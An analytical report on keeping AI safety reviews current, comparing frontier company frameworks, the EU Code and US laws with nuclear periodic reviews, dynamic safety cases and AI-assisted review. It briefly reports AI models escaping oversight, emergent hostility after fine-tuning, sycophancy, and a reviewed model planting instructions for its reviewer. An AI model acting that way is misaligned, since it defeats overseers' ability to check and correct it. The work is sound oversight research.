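The laws depend heavily on frameworks that companies began writing before any law required them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025 and that all twelve frameworks had provisions for updates. Nine of the frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also covered how often to evaluate models.

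Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at first used numerical triggers based on effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase and every three months, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. OpenAI's 2023 draft used a twofold increase. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

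The versions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used in December 2025 relied mainly on what a model could do. OpenAI set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reached the High threshold in biology, for example, if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI promised not to release a model that reached the High threshold until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI required safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind used "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

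Anthropic's earlier safety policy also used thresholds to decide when the company must strengthen its safeguards. A threshold is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it, and AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* reports that Anthropic found this increasingly difficult. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Under the new policy, according to AiNews, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place.

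Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, gives further reasons, including that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. It also expresses regret that people had come to see the policy as a promise to stop development under some conditions, regardless of what competitors did.

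A fixed schedule has a clear advantage over a threshold because the report is due even if nobody can agree on how dangerous the model is. But the schedule sets no deadline for safeguards. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold was supposed to lead to stronger protection, whereas a company can publish a frank report every six months and change nothing.

In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI welcomed the reports because they increase transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

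Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required outside experts to review the company's reports under certain conditions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help keep the company to its public mission, has also been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic's log of policy changes). These reviews are more independent than reviews by the company's own safety staff, but they involve no public authority.

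Anthropic had issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Some of the changes were minor, but a company's safety procedures can change almost as often as its models. This weakens the earlier assumption that a review of the organisation could take 18 months. A reviewer would have to assess a fixed version of both the framework and the model, then check at the end whether the company had since relaxed a rule that the findings depended on.

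### The AI rules beside a nuclear review

The table compares these review duties with a PSR in Great Britain. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the frameworks they were using in December 2025.

| Rules | What is under review | Regular interval | What can bring a review forward | Who checks | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear PSR | The whole plant, its safety case and its organisation | About 10 years | Unexpected ageing, new standards, a change of function or a regulator's order | The operator, then ONR | Improvements with deadlines; ONR can stop the reactor |
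| EU Code: framework | The company's procedures and whether it follows them | 12 months | Incidents, weaker safeguards or new development methods | The company; the AI Office sees updates | A plan to correct the problem |
| EU Code: Model Report | One model, or several closely connected ones | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Changes to the model or its use, incidents or better tests | The company, usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office | More safeguards, restriction or withdrawal; fines under the AI Act |
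| California SB 53 | The framework, and each new model | 1 year; 3 months for internal use | A new or substantially modified model | The company; the state receives some reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The framework, and each new model | 1 year; 3 months for internal use | A new or substantially modified model | The company; a new state office receives some reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
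| Illinois SB 315 (reviews from 2028) | The framework, each new model and compliance with the law | 1 year; 3 months for internal use | A new or substantially modified model | The company and a yearly independent auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Anthropic | Risks from its models, and its safeguards | 3 to 6 months | Certain conditions can require outside review | The company, sometimes with outside experts | Mainly the company's own decision |
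| OpenAI | Each model's dangerous capabilities | Tied mainly to capability | A High or Critical capability | Mainly the company | No release without sufficient safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Each model's dangerous capabilities | Tied mainly to capability | A critical capability level | Mainly the company | Stronger safeguards, or no release |

A six-monthly report is twenty times as frequent as a PSR, but the difference is much smaller relative to the lifetime of the reactor or model. Hartlepool is due to run for 45 years, long enough for four ten-yearly reviews. An AI model with a lifetime of 16 months could have at most two six-monthly updates after its release, and the Code's exceptions may mean that neither is required.

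A PSR covers equipment, analysis, staff and organisation in one global assessment. But an AI developer may review its framework in March, test a model in June and receive an auditor's report in November, and no one has to read all three together. Suppose the framework assumed that two people would check every alert from a filter, and the new model produced ten times as many alerts. Each document might look sound even though the arrangement as a whole had failed. The Code reduces this risk by covering the framework and the models in one system, but the state laws contain nothing like a global assessment.

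### From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Real release dates make the EU rules easier to judge. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. The example below works out what the Code would require for such a pair and does not describe what Anthropic sent to the AI Office.

The report on Fable 5 would be due by 9 June, or by the end of the month if the company used the full 15 business days. Fable 5 passed some sensitive questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a report on Fable 5 alone would leave out part of the system. The Code allows one report to cover several models if readers could not understand the safety measures for one without the other, which seems to apply here.

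Fable 5.1 would need its own assessment before release. The company would have to test the new weights for dangerous abilities, look for changes in behaviour, and check that the safeguards still worked under attack. It would not have to repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". If nothing important had changed in three months, it could probably reuse its description of how it protects the weights from theft, its list of ways a criminal might misuse a model, and its research into how easily people can obtain laboratory equipment.

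Test results would be harder to reuse. Suppose the company had spent a month measuring how much Fable 5 helped novices with laboratory work. If Fable 5.1 were better at explaining experiments, that result might give only a lower limit on how much Fable 5.1 could help. The company could repeat a small part of the study, then repeat the whole study if the results had changed.

Readers of the second report would need to know which results came from which model. The Code requires a company that updates a report to list what has changed and why. A report on a new model must describe how it differs from the company's other models, but the Code does not explicitly require a list of the evidence carried over from them. Adding a date and model version beside each result would be a simple remedy.

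Fable 5 would be due for a six-monthly update on 9 December 2026. By then Fable 5.1 would have been available for three months, and Anthropic could argue that Fable 5 was no longer among its most capable models. Even if the AI Office disagreed, no update would be due unless the model had changed since the last report. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5 available until at least June 2027, so the model could remain in use for a year without a scheduled update.

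This is likely to be common. None of the seven models in the earlier table of release dates stayed the newest of its kind for six months, and the longest lasted 141 days. The exception for forthcoming models would also apply often at the present pace. A company that released a better model every 58 days would be less than a month from its next release about half the time. The six-monthly interval may have looked demanding when the experts drafted the Code, but it now rarely applies, so the protection comes almost entirely from the assessment before release and from the triggers.

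### When a new model resembles an old one

The third exception covers models that resemble one already assessed. Companies that sign the Code accept the principle that they should assess risks continuously but need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

The case for lighter treatment is reasonable. Good safety tests take weeks and require scarce experts, such as biologists who can judge whether a model's advice would work. If a developer releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already tested thoroughly, a full assessment may only confirm what everybody expected, and the experts might do more good by testing the next powerful model. Nuclear regulators accept similar reasoning when they allow one generic review for reactors of the same design.

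The Code calls such a model "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model, and sets three conditions for each severe risk. The company must be unable to foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

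If a model qualifies on every risk, the company need not make the six-monthly updates or publish a summary of its report. For each risk on which the model qualifies, the company also need not use independent evaluators.

The objection is that the company has to assume much of what a full assessment would establish. Two models can have similar abilities and still behave differently. In fine-tuning experiments by Betley, Tan and colleagues, for example, training on insecure code made a model hostile in unrelated conversations, which a test of its biology knowledge would not have been designed to detect. The Code does mention behaviour, but only differences that the company knows about, and a company that looked less carefully would know of fewer.

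Quick tests can also miss differences in ability. Suppose each model scores 90% on 200 independently chosen questions. The 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about six percentage points, so the new model could be noticeably better and still appear equal. The Code tells companies to allow for measurement errors with a wide enough safety margin, but it does not specify how wide.

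The choice of reference model is the weakest point. A company may use a model that has been through the full assessment. It may also use any model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, if it understands that model well and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. An older model may therefore become the standard for a new one without having passed the tests that the Code now requires. In a PSR, the operator would have to compare the older design with modern standards before relying on it.

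The rule is well designed in another respect. A model that has skipped parts of the full assessment does not appear to qualify as a reference for the next one, so a company would have to go back to a fully assessed model, as a good interim review would. It could not let small increases in risk accumulate by comparing each version only with the one before it.

If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious danger, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the missing work on the models that depended on it. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release three more versions in that time. A company might retire a dependent model before the deadline without ever finding out whether it had been safe.

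The exception should matter least for the most powerful new models, since developers usually release them because they score higher. It is better suited to smaller versions and minor updates. For these, a sensible compromise would be to shorten tests of ability when the model resembles an earlier one, but to test behaviour and safeguards in full on every new set of weights. The company would save most of the experts' time and still examine the properties that are hardest to predict from a similar model.

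### Older models and today's standards

Suppose a developer releases a model with a filter that stops 90% of attempts to obtain dangerous help. A year later, it develops a filter that stops 99% and installs it on its newest model. Many organizations and private users still rely on the older model, which lets through ten times as many attempts. In a PSR, the operator would record the difference as a shortfall and either install the better filter or show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

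Under the Code, the developer would probably not have to do either. It must keep the risk acceptable by criteria that it writes and justifies itself. If the old filter was good enough at release and nothing has materially undermined that judgement, the developer has no clear duty to install a better one. A nuclear operator's ALARP duty would still require it to reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable.

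The Code still comes closer to a PSR than the other rules. It requires tests that are at least "state of the art", and a major advance in testing can be a reason to reassess an old model. Its drafters recommended that the Commission update the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, so that the standard would advance. But the scheduled update does not apply to an unchanged model, whereas a reactor unchanged for ten years still needs a PSR.

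The state laws contain no comparable trigger. After a developer publishes its report on a model, it does not have to report again on that model's public use unless it substantially modifies the model or a critical safety incident occurs. The yearly framework review might lead a developer to adopt stricter tests, but the laws do not explicitly require it to apply them to models already in use. Companies could voluntarily go further in their own frameworks. Anthropic's Risk Reports are best suited to this because they cover the company's models together, not only the latest release.

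Developers could argue that this gap will close by itself. They retire most models within 12 to 16 months, and an older model is usually less capable than its replacement, so time spent retesting it might be better spent on the new one. This is a good argument if the model was never capable of serious harm and nobody has since connected it to much more powerful tools.

That argument is weak when a model has dangerous abilities and depends on safeguards to prevent their misuse, because the abilities remain while attackers learn to get past the safeguards. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would not need the most capable model on the market, only one that was capable enough and badly protected. The developer of such a model should have to test the old safeguards against current attacks and then improve them, justify leaving them alone, or withdraw the model. Withdrawal will often be the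 cheapest option, and a developer can withdraw a model far more easily than an owner can shut down a reactor.

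## Ways to keep the justification current while the model changes

Developers replace their main models about every two months, which may be less time than a thorough review needs. A developer could update its safety argument as evidence arrives, ask a regulator to approve some changes in advance, or delay each change until reviewers have finished. Other industries use versions of all three methods, and each works only if someone competent checks the results.

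### Updating the argument continuously

In a dynamic safety case, the developer links claims to monitored indicators, so that a change in the system or its evidence prompts an update. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed this for AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), borrowing methods used for self-driving cars. They note that companies in most industries write a safety case before release and seldom need to update it, and that updating one by hand is expensive.

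The developer first writes the argument in a form that software can check, with each claim listing the narrower claims and evidence it depends on. The developer then gives each important claim a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software marks that claim and every broader claim that depends on it as doubtful, and alerts the people responsible. They investigate, then repair the argument, change the system or withdraw it.

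An indicator can measure something other than the model, such as how quickly the developer responds to an attack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a hypothetical argument that an AI system poses no risk of harm from new kinds of cyberattack. One supporting claim is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect such an attack and take the system offline. A developer could check this with regular drills. If one drill took nine days, the claim would be false even if the model had not changed.

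Software can do only part of the updating, because some claims need manual review, and how long that takes depends on the reviewer. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method for autonomous systems in which engineers mark, at the design stage, the claims that will need fresh evidence later, and estimate what that evidence will cost. After a software update or persistent alerts, they reopen those claims, rank them by cost and importance for safety, and decide whether each needs a mathematical proof, a simulation or a manual review.

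*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* suggests a standard argument for an updated AI model: the developer followed its change procedure, the new version shows no statistically significant decline in safety, the indicators remain within limits declared beforehand, and there are records that someone revalidated and approved the updated case.

The comparison with the previous version is the weakest support, because a test that is too small can miss a decline. A better approach would be to set the largest acceptable decline in advance and require the developer to show that the actual decline is smaller. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1% of test conversations and an update leaves that rate unchanged. The developer would need about 6,200 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual confidence level, that any rise was below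 half a percentage point.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, calls the general approach "continuous recertification" and finds it in cars and medicine. One example is SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for cars, which combines a safety case with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. An unfamiliar input is a useful warning for SMIRK because the system performs a single task. It is less useful for a general-purpose model, which routinely receives unfamiliar requests, most of them harmless.

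### When a model gains a dangerous ability

Suppose a developer justifies releasing a model by arguing that it could not carry out a serious cyberattack even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument and support it with red lines, which are abilities the model must not have. One red line might be breaking into a typical company network without human help. The developer builds a simulated network, gives the model 100 attempts and sets the limit at a 10% success rate. At release the model fails every time, so the developer can be 95% confident that its true success rate in this test is below about 3%.

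Three months later, an outside programmer publishes software that lets the model keep notes, divide an attack into steps and retry the steps that fail. The model's weights have not changed since release day, but when the developer repeats the test with this software, the model succeeds 18 times out of 100. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 27%, so the true rate is probably above the limit.

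In a dynamic safety case, the new result would lead to these steps:

1. The software marks the claim about company networks as false, and the broader claim about serious cyberattacks as unsupported.
2. It finds other arguments that used the old result. For example, the developer may have given some business customers a version with weaker filters because the model seemed harmless.
3. Staff apply restrictions that they chose before release, such as blocking the tools that scan networks.
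4. A second team repeats the test, in case the simulated network had an accidental weakness.
5. If the result holds, the developer has to write a different argument.

The developer would need a new argument, because changing a number in the old one would not repair it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, accepts arguments based on capability tests for models that lack the abilities needed for certain severe risks. This model now has such an ability, so the developer must show that its safeguards would stop people from using that ability. Testing the filters, monitoring and account checks under attack might take a month. The dynamic safety case would have helped the developer restrict the model within hours, but it could not provide evidence that the safeguards work.

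The one-year safety margin in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is meant to cover this kind of improvement, but it is a forecast, and here it would have run out nine months early. The developer also has to repeat the test often enough to notice. A weakness that appeared at a random moment would go undetected for an average of half a week with weekly tests, or three months with tests every six months.

### What continuous updating can miss

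Monitoring covers only the dangers somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in 2025, so a dynamic safety case built on its existing tests would not have raised an alert. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that the initial safety argument still has to be right, especially for the most severe risks.

Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. If a developer checks 200 indicators every week and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will investigate about two false alarms a week, or roughly 100 a year. They may start to dismiss alerts without looking at them properly. Looser thresholds would reduce false alarms but also delay some real warnings.

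Safety cases can also become what safety engineers call paper safety, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes as a bureaucratic exercise in confirming that a system is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, which found experts divided on the question, adds that asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage motivated reasoning. For example, a team that wanted to keep its release date could loosen a threshold after an alert and record this as a routine correction. The developer should therefore treat any change to a threshold as a modification that needs its own justification.

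A British nuclear operator that reviews safety continuously must still complete a PSR every ten years. Under ONR's 2022 guide, the operator could count earlier reviews towards the PSR if it summarised their main findings and had shared the information with ONR along the way. Inspectors had to make sure that every area of the plant was reviewed at least once every ten years. The operator also had to judge whether its continuous process had worked, and could not delay improvements until the full review.

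An AI developer could divide the work similarly. Continuous updating would show whether each known claim still held, and a full review of the organisation every two or three years would show whether the developer was monitoring the right claims.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA before it makes a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another application.

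In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against fixed criteria, and deliver the update;
- an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

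Suppose a hospital uses software that warns nurses when a patient becomes unstable, but it gives too many false alarms. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on more patient data and install the new version, provided that it misses no more unstable patients than the old one. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, that may be an improvement, but the manufacturer would need to go back to the FDA because doctors would use a prediction differently from a warning about a patient's present condition.

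In general, a plan has to keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer can often get permission for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, but by law it must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version since changed under a plan. This prevents approved changes from becoming the baseline for a new device. The EU Code's rule on reference models has a similar effect.

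A change control plan gives a company less freedom than the American nuclear rule on modifications. A nuclear operator judges any change against general criteria, whereas the FDA has already seen the planned change and the tests it must pass. A model that does well in the manufacturer's tests may still not do well in every hospital. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* points to ACR Assess-AI, a programme that monitors imaging AI across many healthcare facilities after deployment.

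### Whether a general-purpose model could have such a plan

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a plan would have to limit particular kinds of change. The table gives an original assessment of which changes a regulator could reasonably approve in advance.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter filter | Yes | It must block at least as much in every dangerous category, not only on average |
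| New wording in the system prompt | Yes, for a stated purpose such as tone | The model must refuse dangerous requests as often as before |
| Access to a fixed list of read-only databases | Probably | The model must resist instructions hidden in the documents |
| A smaller, cheaper version of a reviewed model | Perhaps | The weights are new, so the developer must repeat all tests of behaviour |
| Fine-tuning on new data | Rarely | Narrow training can change behaviour in unrelated areas |
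| A more capable model | No | Nobody knows in advance which abilities it will have |

Developers might ask for a broader plan that let them release any new weights that stayed below agreed scores on a set of tests. This would work only if the tests covered nearly everything that mattered. Missed patients and false alarms come close to covering it for the hospital software, but no set of scores does so for a model that people use for everything from homework to running a company's servers.

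A plan for AI would therefore not cover the new models that raise the most concern. It could still be worthwhile, because reviewers would have more time for those models if they no longer had to read every filter update. The plan should expire after a few months, a fixed number of changes, or any serious incident. An interim review should then check the changes together.

Publishing the developer's plan would also help customers, who may now receive a changed model without notice. A hospital or bank would know which changes to expect and could prepare its own tests.

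### Making the change wait

A hold point is a stage in a project that nobody may pass without permission. At a British nuclear site, the operator's own managers or safety committee can release some hold points, while others need formal consent from the regulator, ONR. ONR gave this consent for Sizewell B to restart after its 2026 refuelling shutdown. The operator finishes its inspections and submits the results, ONR's inspectors examine a sample of the work, and the reactor stays shut until ONR agrees in writing.

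France used a series of hold points to start its newest reactor, Flamanville 3, in 2024. After the regulator allowed EDF to load the fuel, EDF needed the regulator's agreement again before the first chain reaction, before exceeding 25% of full power, and before exceeding 80%. Each stage produced evidence that EDF could not have obtained earlier, while a fault would have done less harm than at higher power.

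An AI regulator could set hold points before a company's staff use a new model widely, before a few hundred outsiders test it, before general release, and before the model gets tools that run code. Reviewers would learn something at each stage, and a developer can withdraw a model more easily from 300 testers than from 300 million users.

Hold points fail when reviewers cannot refuse approval in practice. If a company has announced a release date and customers are waiting, a regulator with few staff may approve whatever the company submits. A strict hold can also delay safety fixes. If someone discovers a way past a filter, the developer should be able to install a stricter one immediately and justify it afterwards.

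### Approval and growth limits in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to a nuclear hold point because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but contains no binding federal safety standards.

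The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before wide release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

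The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of development. It would let CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

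A growth limit could make reviews easier as well as less frequent. If each model were only slightly more capable than the last, more of the old evidence would still apply. But the regulator would have to choose a measure of capability. Scores on a new test can jump within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, while scores on a test that models have nearly mastered have little room to rise. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it would have the same weakness as the thresholds in the state laws, because training methods keep improving and can make a model more capable without more computing power.

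Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about nine more main versions in those 18 months. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

Politicians and companies have proposed other versions. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic circulated its own draft. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

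### Safety, cost and competition

The safety argument for approval is that a company should not judge its own product when a mistake could harm the public. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent testing (ARI, 2026). They pointed to recent cases in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They also argued that voluntary openness goes only as far as the companies allow.

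Waiting for approval has drawbacks, but it need not slow the whole industry much. If every new model waited four weeks for approval, developers could work on the next one in the meantime, so releases would come four weeks later but just as often. The main constraint would be the number of reviewers. Suppose five developers each release a main model every 58 days, and a team takes 27 days to assess one. That is enough work for 2.3 teams, so the regulator would need at least three, and more if releases came in clusters, while with only two the backlog would keep growing.

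The cost would fall more heavily on small developers. A large developer can afford a department to deal with regulators, but a start-up might run out of money during a long wait. The original FRONTIER Act addressed this by covering only developers that invest heavily in AI research. The office of Rep. Obernolte, who co-led that version, said smaller companies could then spend their time on new technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape". This limit is sensible as long as spending remains a reasonable guide to danger, but a small company could one day build a dangerous model cheaply.

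Critics also worry about having too many regulators. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal law should override state laws. This objection is more to duplication than to approval itself. A developer would struggle if it needed separate permission from several states, but a single federal hold point would not create that problem.

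International competition is a harder objection. A company that waits while a foreign rival does not could lose customers, and the public could end up using a model that nobody had reviewed. But companies may be more willing to wait if their rivals must wait too. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, the statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A US-only hold point would still protect Americans from dangerous American models, but it could not control the models that other countries release.

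### Supervisors who stay with the company

Each of these methods needs someone who can recognise a misleading indicator, an overly broad plan or an inadequate test. An inspector who visits once a year may not know the company well enough to do this. Supporters of dedicated continuous supervision therefore want a permanent team of officials for each leading developer, with the right to see internal documents, attend meetings and question staff at any time. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), would also let supervisors prohibit, delay, modify or reverse a model's deployment.

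The nuclear precedent is the NRC's resident inspectors, who have offices at American power plants. They can watch a repair, read the control room's records and notice when staff stop following a procedure. Physical presence matters less at an AI company, where supervisors could examine most records remotely. They might still need to study a model's weights on site, because a copy on a government computer would be another target for thieves.

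Banking may be the better comparison because banks, like AI companies, can change quickly without visible construction work. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks sent it reports at intervals ranging from daily to quarterly, and supervisors met managers to ask how they had reached particular decisions. An AI regulator that assigned 20 people to each of six developers would need 120 supervisors. A government could afford that many but might struggle to recruit them, because the developers would be competing for the same experts.

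Continuous supervision does not guarantee prompt action. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully recognised the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix the known ones quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. It was not among the eight banks with the largest dedicated supervisory teams, but its failure resembles EDF's backlog at Sizewell B. In both cases many of the problems were already known, but nobody had made sure that the company fixed them in time.

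Supervisors who spend years with one company may also come to share its outlook or hope to work there. Wills suggests assigning them to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised, and examining the same question at several companies at once. The last measure would also show whether one developer's tests were much easier than its competitors'.

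The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would come close to this model. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also calls for independent monitors inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors may be reluctant to lose a client, so government supervisors would clearly be more independent, though perhaps not more expert.

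### Using AI to speed up the review

AI could help supervisors and developers keep safety cases current as models change. It can read millions of records, invent new attacks on a filter, and trace which claims depend on an outdated test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* envisages software that builds and updates safety cases, a separate tool for officials or accredited reviewers to check them, and a registry that stores the approved versions.

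The work that AI can't accelerate limits how much faster a review can get. Suppose a review takes 60 days, and AI can do 80% of the work 20 times as fast. That part shrinks from 48 days to 2.4, but the other 12 days remain, so the review takes a little over two weeks. Interviews with staff and experiments with human volunteers would probably take up much of those 12 days. Two weeks would still be a large improvement for a model that stays the newest for two months.

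It is hard to know whether to trust the reviewing system. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that AI tools may select, summarise or even produce the evidence in a safety case, while the system changes too fast for people to maintain the case easily by hand. It recommends recording which evidence AI generated, what authority people have delegated, what remains unknown and which events would invalidate the argument. Without this record, a human reviewer might approve a clear summary without learning that it left out the worst test result.

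A reviewing model may also miss the same flaws as the model it reviews, particularly if the same company trained both. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But if the second reviewer misses half of the flaws that the first one missed, together they miss 5%. A model from another developer might make more independent mistakes, though companies often train on similar data. The model under review could also influence the reviewer, for example if its records contained text that the reviewer treated as an instruction.

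People can test the reviewer by planting flaws for it to find. If it finds every flaw in a random set of 59, they can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of flaws of the same kind. The test gives little evidence of how well it would find flaws that nobody has imagined, which are the flaws a reviewer is most needed for.

A cautious developer would therefore let AI raise concerns freely but not dismiss serious ones, because a wrongly dismissed concern could leave a dangerous model in use, while a false alarm takes up a few hours of an expert's time. Experts should decide whether to close each serious finding, and they should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the AI found nothing. The developer should treat a new version of the reviewing model as a change of method, and run the old and new versions on the same safety case before relying on the new one.
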